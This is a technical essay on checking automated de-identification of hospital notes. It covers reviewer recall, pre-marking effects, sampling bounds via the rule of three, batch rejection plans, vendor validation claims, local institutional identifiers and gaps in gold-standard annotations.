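The analyst missed about 17 identifiers in the first hundred notes and 11 in the second hundred, even though the second hundred contained about 40% more identifiers. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of pre-marking. There was only one analyst, who always reviewed the pre-marked notes second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The gold standard is also less reliable because the two people who built it started by correcting the analyst's marks and could have overlooked the same words.

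Pre-marking saved a smaller share of the analyst's time when the notes were long. The analyst worked in rounds of 20 notes, and pre-marking halved the time in the three rounds with the shortest notes but cut it by only 24% in the round with the longest. Across the pre-marked notes, the analyst covered about 550 words a minute, nearly twice the 300 that Neamatullah and colleagues give for doctors. This suggests that the analyst was skimming the text between marks.

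A rough calculation suggests that starting from the model's marks made the analyst more likely to overlook identifiers. On a separate set of test notes, the model alone missed 6.5% of the identifiers. The analyst, working unaided, missed 2.4%. If the analyst had also missed 2.4% of what the model left unmarked, only 0.16% of the identifiers would have remained. In fact 1.1% remained, about seven times as many. This would mean the analyst caught around 83% of the model's misses, compared with 97.6% of all identifiers when working unaided. The calculation rests on just 11 missed identifiers and on a model score from other notes, and the identifiers that a model misses may also be harder for people to see. But the result fits the worry that Jonnagaddala and colleagues had about starting from software's marks.

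Poor marks cause a different problem. South, Mowery and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, gave seven people sample documents written for training medical transcriptionists. Each person worked through 15 batches of 35 documents. Seven of the batches, chosen at random, came with marks from a program built for US veterans' hospitals and not adapted to these documents. Of the program's marks, 67% were wrong. Almost half of its marks were on medical terms named after people, which it mistook for the names of people or hospital units. The software made the same mistake with Hale's two diseases.

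Pre-marking saved no time in this experiment. People took 13.6 seconds per mark with the program's help and 13.7 without it, presumably because they spent as long deleting wrong marks as they would have spent adding right ones. Recall hardly changed, from 82% without the program's marks to 80% with them. Precision fell from 91% to 81%, so people must have left a fair number of the wrong marks in place. These scores cover everything the team asked people to mark, including medical terms as a separate category, so they can't be compared directly with the CardiacAI scores.

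South and colleagues warn that people may trust marks too much when the software is highly precise. A hospital is unlikely to keep using software that is wrong two times out of three, so excessive trust is probably the bigger danger in practice. Pre-marking also leaves the reviewer looking for missed identifiers that are as rare as they would be in cleaned output, even though many marked ones are visible.

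A hospital can measure how much its reviewers rely on the software's marks by hiding a few correct ones and counting how many the reviewers put back. This test uses real identifiers already in the note, so nobody has to invent any, and the software can restore the hidden marks before release. As with planted identifiers, the identifiers left unmarked should resemble those the software tends to miss.

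South and colleagues also provided a search tool that seems worth copying. When someone marked a name, the tool could search for the same text in the rest of the document or the whole batch and offer each match for approval. People used it for only 640 of their 17,643 marks, but those marks took 5.2 seconds each, and only 16 were wrong. With a tool like this, a reviewer who notices "Ruth" in one of Hale's notes could remove the name from all the others.

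### What the software should have left in

A reviewer who checks only for leaks has no reason to object when the software removes too much. Kuo and colleagues tested a small language model, Llama-3-8B, that found 99.0% of the identifiers in UK hospital reports after seeing five worked examples. But its precision was 7.7%, so about 12 of every 13 words it marked were not identifiers. Judged only on leaks, it would beat the study's best-balanced system, which found 95.0%.

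Some wrong removals, such as the loss of "the", are harmless, but others change what the note says about the patient. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two. They ran several de-identification programs on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta and on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The identifiers in MIMIC-III had already been removed, so they first filled the gaps with invented ones. For three programs on each collection, they drew 500 wrong removals at random. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal had changed clinically relevant information, and physicians then rated how serious the change was.

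| Records | Software | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | Of these, serious | Estimated relevant words lost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 22 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2.1 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 13.9 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4.3 |
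| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 12.6 |

Llama 3.3 is a large language model, and the others are programs or smaller models built or trained to find identifiers. The last column, which is not from the study, multiplies the share of relevant removals in each sample by the total number of words the program wrongly removed, then divides by the number of documents. This changes the ranking. On the referral letters, Llama 3.3 had the highest share of relevant removals in its sample, but it wrongly removed only 2,404 words, while the other two removed 18,485 and 29,609, so it probably did the least damage. ClinicalBERT did best on the discharge summaries, though its earlier training on the same collection may have helped.

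Physicians rated most of the relevant losses as serious in every sample. Because the results differed greatly between the two collections, a hospital cannot assume that software that loses little information from one type of record will lose little from another.

A label shows a reviewer that something was removed, which may be enough when the next word is "disease", but it doesn't help when a language model adds text. Kuo and colleagues found invented text throughout the output of another small model, Gemma-7b, including an injury the patient had supposedly suffered a month earlier. Invented text reads like the rest of the note, so a reviewer can detect it only by comparing the note with the original. Software can do most of the comparison, because everything outside the marked passages should match the original word for word, and a person need only check the mismatches. Kuo and colleagues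 saw no invented text from the programs built for de-identification or from the two larger commercial language models.

Judging whether a removal matters is harder to automate. Aghakasiri and colleagues had people compare 20 notes sentence by sentence with their cleaned versions, then checked two automatic measures against the results. One measure, from an earlier study, is the overlap between the diagnosis codes predicted from a note before and after cleaning. Its correlation with the human judgements was -0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on the summaries, so it was not a useful guide. Losing a test result or a patient's occupation can affect treatment without changing any diagnosis code. Their own measure, in which a language model compares short stretches of the two versions, had a correlation of 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the summaries. That might be good enough to choose which notes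 a person should review, at least for records like the letters.

With two to 14 relevant words to restore per document, reviewers won't be able to fix a million notes by hand. They can do more good by reporting patterns. If the software deletes "Fabry" in one note, it probably deletes it in all of them, and a single entry in a list of exceptions would correct them all. Where reviewers do restore words in individual notes, the hospital might let one person remove a word but require two to agree before restoring one, because leaking a surname is worse than making a note less useful by removing a diagnosis.

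### Letting reviewers see the originals

The obvious objection to showing reviewers the originals is that more people then read patients' records. If reviewers read all one million notes, they will see every patient's details to catch leaks in about 77,000 notes.

The objection has some force, but it is less bad for a reviewer to see a patient's record than for a release to expose the patient. The hospital knows who its reviewers are, can hold them to a duty of confidentiality and can check what they have opened. It has much less control over the people who receive the notes, and none if it publishes them.

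There is a little evidence that the public accepts human involvement. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* reports the views of an 18-member citizens' jury in the UK. Sixteen jurors were comfortable or somewhat comfortable with a researcher or healthcare professional de-identifying free text, 17 with a computer doing it, and all 18 with a combination of the two. Anyone who de-identifies a note has to read it, so the jurors were in effect accepting that someone would see the originals. But the jury was too small to show what the wider public thinks, and its members worried that free text might contain offhand comments or details about other patients.

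Access should go to people who work for the data custodian (the organisation legally responsible for the original records) or under its direct control. They should not belong to the research team that will receive the notes, because de-identification is meant to keep patients' names from that team. Someone who lives near Millbrook is more likely to recognise the village's name, but also more likely to know Margaret Hale. The hospital could let reviewers decline to review notes about anyone they know.

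The CardiacAI system is a reasonable model for the review setting. The original notes stay in one central store inside a secure environment with restricted internet access, and analysts read them through a web browser. Only approved users can open a given project. The system's database records the position and type of each identifier but not the words, so the review does not create a second list of patients' names. UK researchers already work under comparable conditions. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* discusses the country's secure data environments, which follow the "Five Safes", tests covering people, projects, settings, data and outputs. A hospital could apply the same tests to its reviewers.

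Some annotation tools would be unsuitable. The CardiacAI developers compared their system with several others, including one that admits anyone with a session's web address and one in which all users of a project share an access key. With a shared key, the hospital could not tell from its logs who had opened a note. The CardiacAI system saves the analyst's name and the time with every mark. A hospital should also log each time someone opens a note, since a person who reads Hale's record out of curiosity and marks nothing would otherwise leave no trace.

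A hospital can reduce the exposure further by starting reviewers on labelled output and revealing the original one word at a time. A missed identifier is visible among the labels, so the reviewer can find "Millbrook" without seeing anything else about Hale. They can click on the label in "NAME's disease" to see the original word, and the system logs the request. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and it would leave more of the work to software. If identifiers are replaced with invented text, the reviewer has no label to click on, so the software would have to compare the two versions of the note. It would also have to search for misspellings of Hale's name, because showing the reviewer a panel of her known identifiers would reveal who she is.

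## Reviewing a sample instead of every record

Reviewers would need 13 to 14 person-years to read all million notes alongside the originals, and they would see every patient's details. Reading a sample of 400 notes would take about ten hours and show them the details of at most 400 patients.

In return, the hospital gives up on finding most of the leaks. If 77,000 of the million notes contain a leak, a random 400 will include about 31 of them, and correcting those leaves nearly all the others in place. A sample measures how well the software works by giving the hospital an estimate of how many notes contain a leak or, if the reviewers find none, an upper limit on that number. It cannot show that Margaret Hale's note is clean unless her note is in the sample.

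### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of the notes contain a leak. A note drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n random notes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the 95% upper bound, the value at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, all n notes would be clean less than one time in 20.

The bound is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

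For 400 clean notes the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%, so up to 7,500 of the million notes could still contain a leak. The size of the archive barely affects this percentage, but a larger archive puts more patients at risk, since 0.75% of 50 million notes is 375,000. To lower the bound to 100 notes in a million, reviewers would have to read 30,000 notes and find no leaks.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every leak. If they notice only a share r of the notes with leaks, the rule of three limits p × r rather than p, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × r). The next table applies this to 400 notes in which the reviewers found no leaks, using recall figures from the earlier experiments.

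| Reviewer recall | Upper bound | Notes affected in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, about the level of single readers in the 2006 study | 0.79% | 7,900 |
| 81%, junior doctors reading nursing notes | 0.93% | 9,300 |
| 27%, readers who saw only surrogates | 2.8% | 27,800 |

Reviewers with 27% recall would have to read about 1,480 notes to reach the 0.75% that perfect reviewers reach with 400. Showing them the originals takes less work than having them read nearly four times as many notes. The adjustment is slightly too large, because a reviewer has four chances to notice a problem in a note with four leaks.

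Few current systems would produce a sample of 400 notes with no leaks. With eight identifiers per note, the software needs recall of about 99.9% to keep the share of notes with leaks down to 0.75%. Clustered leaks are harder to rule out. If one clinic wrote 20,000 of the million notes and all of them contain leaks, a random sample of 400 has about a 0.03% chance of including none of them. If the clinic wrote only 2,000 notes, the chance rises to 45%.

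### An audit that found nothing

In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026) audited notes about cancer patients from two Japanese hospitals. Their software replaces every character with an asterisk, then restores only the medical terms it recognises and words on an approved list. Two auditors checked 400 of the resulting narratives for names, initials, facility names, addresses, telephone numbers and patient numbers, and found none.

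The collection contained 38,841 documents, so by the rule of three, up to 291 of them could contain leaks. The two auditors overlapped on only about 30 of the 400 narratives, so most seem to have had a single reader. If that reader had 81% recall, the limit rises to about 360 documents. Actual recall was probably higher, because a surviving name would stand out among asterisks as "Millbrook" does among labels. The result doesn't cover dates, which the project kept so that researchers could follow the timing of treatment.

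These limits are only illustrations, because the rule of three assumes that every note had the same chance of selection. Mochizuki and colleagues sampled notes from each cancer type in proportion to its number of patients, not its number of notes. Rectal cancer patients had about 11 notes each and prostate cancer patients about seven, so a rectal cancer note was roughly 40% less likely to be sampled than a prostate cancer note. Weighting each cancer type by its share of the notes would correct for this, but would probably not change the limits much. The exclusion of cancer types with fewer than 50 verifiable cases matters more. The audit provides no limit for notes about those cancers, and their patients are among the easiest to recognise from a diagnosis.

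Mochizuki and colleagues call the audit a "sanity check" and say that identifiers may remain outside the sample. For routine releases, they plan to combine manual review of samples with automatic searches for patterns such as telephone numbers. They also say that extending the system to 50 or more sites would require checking its performance at each one.

### Which notes to draw

The rule of three holds without adjustment only for a simple random sample, but reviewing such a sample can be an inefficient use of time. To write detection rules, researchers in *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling* drew 11,182 radiology reports at random from the 11.2 million held by a South Korean hospital. Only 1,112 of them contained any identifier before cleaning. Reviewers auditing a random sample of cleaned reports from that archive would spend about nine-tenths of their time on reports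 that never contained an identifier.

A stratified sample divides the notes into groups, such as note types, and draws from each one. For *Performance of Automatic De-identification Across Different Note Types* (2021), researchers at the University of Washington drew 100 notes from each of ten types. Pain management, discharge and social work notes had the most identifiers for their length, and radiology and nursing notes had far fewer. Social work notes contained 119 of the 141 health plan details. If social work notes make up 1% of an archive, a random sample of 400 will include about four of them, which is too few to show whether the software removes health plan details.

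Drawing equal numbers from unequal groups distorts the overall leak rate unless the hospital weights each group by its share of the archive. Suppose reviewers find leaks in ten of 100 social work notes and in none of 900 other notes. The raw rate is 1%, but if social work notes are 1% of the archive, the weighted estimate is 0.1%. Dividing the sample also makes the estimate for each group less precise. If 400 notes cover ten types equally, a type with no leaks in its 40 sampled notes could still have leaks in up to 7.5% of all its notes.

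To build SHIELD, Posada and colleagues used a program that repeatedly chose notes from groups the collection did not yet cover well, defined by age, sex, race, ethnicity, note type and note length. This is a good way to find where software fails, but it doesn't give a leak rate for the whole archive because it deliberately under-represents common kinds of note. To estimate the uncertainty in their scores, they resampled whole notes rather than individual identifiers, repeating this 2,000 times, which allows for misses that cluster within a note. A hospital should also resample whole notes when estimating the uncertainty in its own audit results.

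For manual quality control, Stanford staff read a sample of the notes most likely to contain leaks. According to *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020), the archive held about 100 million notes, half of them no longer than about 100 words. Staff start from the top 200 note types, draw 1,000 notes at random, and read the 100 with the most identifiers or the most words, because these have far more places where a leak could occur than 100 ordinary notes.

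Finding no missed identifiers in those 100 notes would be encouraging, but the rule of three would not apply. If staff rank notes by how many identifiers the software found, a short note in which it missed all of them would also go to the bottom of the list. The check is also an awkward fit for Safe Harbor, the legal route Stanford chose, because a sample can't show that no identifiers remain.

Later measurements suggest that the software needed checking. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, ran Stanford's earlier tool on the SHIELD notes and measured recall of 39%, compared with 88% for its replacement. At 39%, the tool would leave about 4.5 identifiers in an average SHIELD note. Even reviewers who noticed only 27% of these would find about 120 in 100 notes, so the failure should have been obvious. Either the manual checks found many leaks or, quite possibly, the tool did better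 in service than in the test. In service it also searched for each patient's known details, which may not have been possible in the test. The test also counted an identifier as missed if the tool put it in the wrong category, even though the tool might still have removed it.

Stanford combines sample review with other safeguards. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, the university classifies even de-identified patient data as high risk. After privacy training, researchers work with the data on a secure platform, and they sign an agreement not to share it or try to identify anyone.

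The hospital must also decide whether to sample notes or patients. In the Japanese collection, the 291 documents that might contain leaks could be the complete records of about 28 patients, or single documents from 291 patients, 7.9% of everyone in the collection. Sampling notes can't show which. To put an upper limit on the share of patients affected, the hospital has to draw patients at random and read all their notes. This takes longer, since 300 patients with ten notes each means 3,000 notes, or about 73 hours of reading. But it also lets a reviewer notice that the software left "Ruth" in one of Hale's notes after removing it from the others.

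For most archives, it would be sensible to review a random sample of notes to measure the leak rate, plus a smaller targeted sample to look for faults. The hospital should keep the two results separate, because combining them would make the overall leak rate look worse than it is and make it impossible to compare one release with the next.

### When to reject a batch

Before the review starts, the hospital should decide how many notes with leaks it will tolerate in the sample. Otherwise the people who want the data released will be tempted to explain away the leaks reviewers find. Under Safe Harbor the limit has to be zero, but under Expert Determination the expert can set a higher one.

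Suppose the limit is leaks in 1% of notes. Under each plan in the next table, a batch at that limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column shows how often a batch with leaks in only 0.2% of its notes would pass.

| Reject the batch if reviewers find leaks in | Notes to read | Reading time | Chance that the better batch passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 note or more | 300 | 7 hours | 55% |
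| 2 notes or more | 475 | 12 hours | 75% |
| 3 notes or more | 630 | 15 hours | 87% |
| 4 notes or more | 776 | 19 hours | 93% |

The zero-leak plan in the first row is no better at stopping a bad batch than the others, and it rejects nearly half of the good batches. The plan in the last row takes 12 more hours but is usually worth it, because a false rejection can waste days of work. If reviewers have 81% recall, each plan needs about 23% more notes, which raises the largest sample from 776 to about 960.

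A hospital could set different limits for different kinds of leak. For example, it could tolerate three notes with a stray date but reject the batch for a single patient's full name. It would then need to report a separate bound for names, since even if a sample of 776 notes contains no names, about 0.4% of the batch could still contain them.

When a batch fails, correcting only the sampled notes would achieve little, because the unread notes would still have the same leak rate. The hospital should hold the whole batch, look for the cause, fix the software and run every note through it again. Reviewers should then read a fresh sample, since the developers have already used the first one to make the repair. If all the leaks came from one clinic, the hospital could set that clinic's notes aside, but it should release the rest only if a new sample from them passes. If nobody can find the cause,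 the hospital can either have reviewers read every note or not release the batch.

If a batch fails, the hospital should not simply draw another sample. A batch with leaks in 1% of its notes has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Even when a batch passes, the reviewers should correct any leaks they found and search the whole batch for the same names and formats. Recipients should know the bound on the leak rate as well as the result, because nearly 10,000 notes in a passing batch of a million could contain leaks.

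These plans don't work well for small daily releases. A registry that releases 100 notes a day can't establish a 1% limit for one day's notes without reading nearly all of them. It could read 30 a day and combine the results, but reaching 300 notes would take ten days, and by then the registry would have released 1,000.

### Releasing notes that nobody has read

Some archives grow too quickly for people to review every record. Providence, a US hospital group, expected to process between 100,000 and 500,000 notes a day. At 87.3 seconds per note, one person would need between 16 months and nearly seven years to read a single day's notes. In a test, the software processed 500,000 notes in about two and a half hours.

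Kocaman, Ul Haq and Talby (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue for doing without manual review. They describe a system that has automatically de-identified more than a billion notes, and they say several organisations have independently certified it. They cite the 81% recall of a single human reader to show that people are not a reliable standard. They also count surrogates as a second layer of protection.

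All three work for John Snow Labs, which sells the system, and Talby is its chief executive. Their published tests are small. In a comparison with three cloud services on 100 notes, the system found 93% of patients' names. In a comparison with ChatGPT on 25 notes, it missed 41 of 562 identifiers. A later comparison, *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (2025), used 48 documents. The system beat its competitors in all these tests, but that doesn't show that its output is safe to release without a person reading it first.

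Providence's own staff provide better but less favorable evidence. In *Lessons Learned De-Identifying 700 Million Patient Notes with Spark NLP*, a 2021 talk at a conference run by John Snow Labs, Tomer reports that experts read 1,000 random notes after cleaning and found 281 leaks. Tomer expresses this as leaks in 0.81% of sentences, but it is also more than one leak for every four notes. At that rate, 700 million notes would contain about 197 million leaks.

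A year later, *Deidentifying 700mm Patient Notes* (Mico and Taiyab, 2022) reported results for a version that combined two models with hand-written patterns. Mico and Taiyab sampled 683 notes, stratified by sex, race and location. The software marked 98% of the identifiers, but 13% of the notes still contained at least one, down from 75% before cleaning. Allowing for sampling error, the true share was probably between about 10% and 16%.

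The 98% is also an average across categories that differ widely. Dates made up 83% of the identifiers, and the software missed fewer than 1% of them. Patients' names made up 11% of the identifiers before cleaning and 63% of the 106 that remained. This implies that the software missed about 13% of the names, and 8.5% of the notes still contained one. At that rate, about 60 million of 700 million notes would still contain a patient's name.

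Mico and Taiyab chose 683 notes because a sample that size would estimate a share of around 80% to within three percentage points. This was enough to reveal a 13% problem, but not to compare small groups of patients. Among notes that contained identifiers, 33% of those about Asian patients still had one after cleaning, compared with 17% for white patients. The sample included only 42 notes about Asian patients, so the gap amounts to about five notes. Mico and Taiyab say they would need a larger sample to know whether the gap was real.

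The system has since improved, according to *Automated De-Identification, Consistent Obfuscation, and Regulatory Grade Validation*, which covers two billion notes. It reports that the software obscured 99% of identifiers and that an outside body certified the result under Expert Determination. To pass, the "prevalence" of identifiers had to be below 5%. If "prevalence" means the share of notes with a surviving identifier, as it does for Mico and Taiyab, the 2022 version would have failed. A version that just passed could leave identifiers in up to 100 million notes. John Snow Labs' *Delivering Regulatory-Grade, Automated, Multimodal Medical Data De-Identification* says that Expert Determination requires an error rate below 1%, but HHS sets no such number.

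The validation also included an attack, in which a team spent three months trying to identify any of 790 randomly selected patients and failed. By the rule of three, a team with the same skills, time and information could identify at most about 0.4% of patients. Such an attack is valuable because it tests for the harm that de-identification is meant to prevent, whereas a leak count treats a stray date and a full name alike. But the result doesn't show that the notes were free of leaks, and someone with more information, such as a patient's neighbour, might still be able to identify a patient.

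In this deployment, a compliance team manually reviewed more than 35,000 notes, according to John Snow Labs' sales page *Medical Data De-identification*. That is only about one note in 57,000, but at 87.3 seconds each, the review would still take about 850 hours. The page does not give the number of leaks the team found, which a buyer would need to calculate a bound on the leak rate.

Providence's results support releasing most notes unread when the archive is very large, the recipients are subject to controls and people check a proper sample. They don't support skipping the sample, because a sample exposed the missed names in 2022. Another hospital that buys the same software can't rely on Providence's figures, because its notes contain different names and clinics and use different formats, but it can read a sample of 776 of its own notes in about 19 hours.

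## Checking the system before it is put to use

A sample can show a hospital how often its software fails only if the reviewers know what counts as a failure. If nobody has decided whether the hospital's own initials are an identifier, one reviewer will report them and another will not. Before the system goes into service, the hospital needs to define a failure, choose the notes for the test, set an acceptable error rate and decide which kinds of note the system should not handle.

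Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later because the software repeats them in every note. Someone who works at Margaret Hale's clinic could list the surrounding villages in a few minutes. If nobody asks them, reviewers will have to catch "Millbrook" and the names of its neighbours one at a time in the clinic's 20,000 notes. If the mistake is found after release, the hospital would have to run the software again and ask every recipient to replace their copies.

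### Identifiers that only local people recognise

Safe Harbor's list of identifiers ends with a catch-all for other unique details, and hospitals disagree about what it covers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (PHI is protected health information, a term in US law), Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) apply it to the initials of Texas Children's Hospital ("TCH") and the names of its buildings. They argue that a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment may together identify a child with cancer. Stanford's *PHI Labeling Metrics* puts the names of doctors and hospitals outside the Safe Harbor definition, but adds that hiding them may be important when sharing data.

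Stanford's distinction is hard to defend on privacy grounds. Under its *PHI Labeling Guidelines*, annotators mark a hospital's full address, which anyone can look up from the hospital's name. It may be more useful to ask what a name adds to what recipients already know. If they know that every note comes from Texas Children's, they learn nothing new from "TCH", but the name of a small clinic could narrow the search to a few patients.

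A hospital should write down how it has decided to treat details that identify the institution, because software often leaves them in. *Morpheus* (2026) tested Greek software on 500 invented discharge summaries. Of the 271 identifiers the software left in, 199 concerned the institution, mainly the hospital's letterhead.

### Telling the software what to look for

Palacios and colleagues tested whether written instructions could fix the problem. They randomly selected 100 notes on 96 patients from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's, and three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The team then ran eight large language models, two purpose-built de-identification systems and two simpler pattern-based programs on the notes. The models' first instructions listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories, with examples.

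Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall and precision under these instructions, but it missed 211 identifiers. Of these, 61 were local: 38 abbreviated institution names, 15 building or facility names, and eight department or clinic codes. In a phrase like "seen at TCH Main Campus", the models misclassified "TCH" as a medical abbreviation.

The second set of instructions named four more categories: staff names next to professional credentials, pager numbers, institutions and their abbreviations, and buildings. Naming these categories reduced the number of local identifiers that Sonnet missed from 61 to 13. A third set added examples of what to leave alone, such as clock times, test results and drug doses.

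| Instructions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor categories only | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| With local categories | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| With local categories and things to leave alone | 96.9% | 82.9% |

The recall gain is probably slightly overstated, because the team wrote the new instructions after studying the errors in the same 100 notes. The same instructions also won't suit every model. Adding the local categories cut the recall of another model, MiniMax M2.5, by 14 percentage points.

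Still, a few lines of text recovered most of the missing local identifiers without any retraining. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 more elaborate arrangements, including some in which one model checked another's work, but none balanced recall and precision better than a single pass with the third set of instructions. In their view, this is because a second pass adds no information about what the hospital wants removed, which someone at the hospital has to supply.

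### Gaps in the gold standard

The models also removed 414 items that were missing from the gold standard, and each one counted as a mistake in the scoring. A specialist on the team examined 49 of them and confirmed that all were identifiers, including hospital abbreviations, building names and operating room codes. These 49 came from the ten notes in which the models and the gold standard differed most, so the result doesn't show that all 414 were identifiers.

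The 49 items contained 22 different terms. When the team marked those terms everywhere they appeared in the ten notes, the number of identifiers rose from 1,531 to 1,758. The original annotators had therefore found at most 87% of the identifiers in these notes, even though their training covered local identifiers. Perhaps they no longer noticed names they used every day. They had also settled questions by consensus instead of marking the notes independently, so the team could not measure how often they disagreed, which might have revealed the missed identifiers.

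The gaps in the original gold standard made the software look much better than it was. With the first instructions, Sonnet's recall on the ten notes was 97.2% against that standard and 84.7% against the corrected one. Both figures correspond to about 1,490 identifiers found, so the model had missed nearly all of the 227 identifiers added in the correction, and the original standard had not counted those misses. With the third set of instructions, it removed 222 of the 227, and its recall was 98.1%.

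A hospital that trusted the original gold standard could have chosen the wrong version of the instructions. The first version had the best balance of recall and precision on that standard, which counted the removal of many local names as errors. The third version did better on the corrected standard.

Before scoring a system, a hospital should have someone check the items that the software removed but the annotators did not mark. This need not take long if the reviewer judges each term only once. In the Texas notes, decisions on 22 terms added 227 identifiers to the gold standard. The reviewer should know the hospital well and be free to decide that a term is not an identifier. Otherwise, the gold standard will come to match the software's output.

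This audit can't reveal an identifier that both the annotators and the software missed. Using several kinds of software helps but doesn't solve the problem, since about a fifth of the misses by the four leading models were common to all four. The corrected Texas standard probably has gaps too. Sonnet still made more than 300 apparent false removals in the ten notes, and an informal look suggested that many were dates nobody had marked.

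### Why another hospital's score is a poor guide

A program's score changes greatly from one collection to another, so a hospital may not be able to rely on a published score instead of building its own test. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, ran six programs on six collections. The table shows the share of names, counted word by word, that three of the programs found. RoBERTa is a language model trained on the i2b2 2014 collection. The other two use rules and dictionaries. Neamatullah and colleagues developed theirs on the nursing notes, and PyDeID's developers used notes from the same Boston hospital.

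| Collection | RoBERTa | Neamatullah and colleagues' software | PyDeID |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014 | 72% | 81% | 94% |
| i2b2 2006 | 63% | 39% | 47% |
| Boston nursing notes | 39% | 97% | 97% |
| Australian pathology reports | 82% | 70% | 86% |
| Toronto radiology reports | 14% | 50% | 57% |
| Hamilton radiology reports | 63% | 68% | 93% |

In the nursing notes, the dictionary tools found 97% of the names and the trained model found 39%, but both dictionary tools had the advantage of familiar data. On i2b2 2006, whose creators deliberately used odd names such as "Bell Nexbeathefarst", the dictionary tools found fewer than half the names and the trained model did better. Moore and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa struggled with the nursing notes and the Toronto reports because most names in its training notes appear at the top, near the record number. In those two collections, names could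 appear anywhere.

Every program also scored below its developers' published results, even on the same collection. This is partly, again, because definitions of identifying information differ. Philter's developers, for example, had dropped professions, country names and ages under 90 from the gold standard before scoring.

A score from one department may not hold in another. Palacios and colleagues found that TiDE, Stanford's earlier tool, had recall of 76% on the cancer notes and about 97% on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital. The neurology collection was designed for use with TiDE, which may have raised its recall there, but a hospital that tested only those notes would have greatly overestimated the tool's recall on the cancer notes.

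Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues found a smaller drop in Belgium (*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, 2026). A model they trained on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital detected 98.9% of the identifying text in other notes from that hospital but 87.0% in notes from a general practice. A second model, trained only on invented notes with deliberately varied formats, did worse on the hospital's notes (96.1%) but better on the general practice's (90.3%). The first model had apparently learned some patterns specific to the hospital's notes. One physician marked the identifying text in all the general-practice notes, so part of the drop could reflect how that physician decided what to mark.

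### Choosing and marking the test notes

Outside scores are not sufficient, so the hospital has to build its own test. *PHI Labeling Process* describes Stanford's method. Staff draw a million notes at random, then use the diversity program used to build SHIELD to pick a small set covering different patients and note types. GPT-4 marks likely identifiers, and two people review each note using written guidelines with examples and decision trees for doubtful cases. An experienced annotator settles every disagreement. Posada and colleagues used 12 annotators for SHIELD.

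The method is thorough, but another hospital should change three things before copying it. The program balances types of patient and note, but not where the notes were written, so it could skip Hale's clinic and its unusual dates. Adding the clinic or department to the list would fix this.

Stanford also selects notes whose lengths fall in the middle half of the range. This keeps the work manageable, but it leaves out the longest notes, which have the most places for a leak. A hospital that releases long notes needs to include some in its test.

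The third problem is that both annotators start from GPT-4's marks. If they both overlook a name that GPT-4 missed, they agree with each other and the name stays unmarked in the gold standard. The heart-records experiment suggested that people reading pre-marked text are more likely to overlook what the software missed. Having people mark some of the notes unaided would show how often this happens.

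The hospital should also calculate the final score on notes that the developers have not learned from. Burkin divided each collection by patient, so that the names in one patient's notes could not appear in both halves.

### Setting the pass mark and the limits

Software can meet an overall recall target even if it misses every local identifier. In the Texas gold standard, 72% of the identifiers were dates and 22% were names. The two categories with the most local identifiers made up only 3.7%, so software that missed every item in them could still reach 96.3% recall overall. The hospital should set a minimum for each category and check the results for each site separately.

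Rare categories need extra test notes. SHIELD contains only 82 web addresses, and Posada and colleagues' best small model found 67% of them, with a margin of error from 52% to 83%. A hospital can't tell from such a result whether the software meets an 80% target.

The pass mark also needs a limit on over-redaction. With the first instructions, DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall than Sonnet on the Texas notes (98.3% against 96.0%), so it would win on recall alone, but it made 2,264 apparent false removals against Sonnet's 679. Some of those apparent errors were probably correct removals, which is another reason to audit the gold standard before comparing systems.

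The system should process only the kinds of notes it has been tested on. The Antwerp model's results, for example, would justify using it on that hospital's notes but not on letters from general practices. The same restriction should apply to note length. Texas Children's export system cut off five of the 100 notes at 32,767 characters, so the study did not test how the models handle text beyond that point.

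### What a certificate covers

Some hospitals pay an outside body to certify their system. *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) documents the certification of the system at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The software is a later version of Philter that also searches each note for the patient's known details. In each of five rounds, ArcherHall, a data forensics company, searched a fresh random batch of two million cleaned notes for more than 70 million identifiers from UCSF's databases. Its staff checked the matches by hand, and UCSF used the confirmed leaks to improve the software.

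| Main improvement before the round | Leaks in two million notes |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,900 |
| Catching names that are also ordinary words, such as "Long" | 848 |
| Refining the name search and handling patients over 90 | 380 |
| Catching partial addresses and names joined to numbers | 112 |
| Removing towns with fewer than 30,000 people | 0 |

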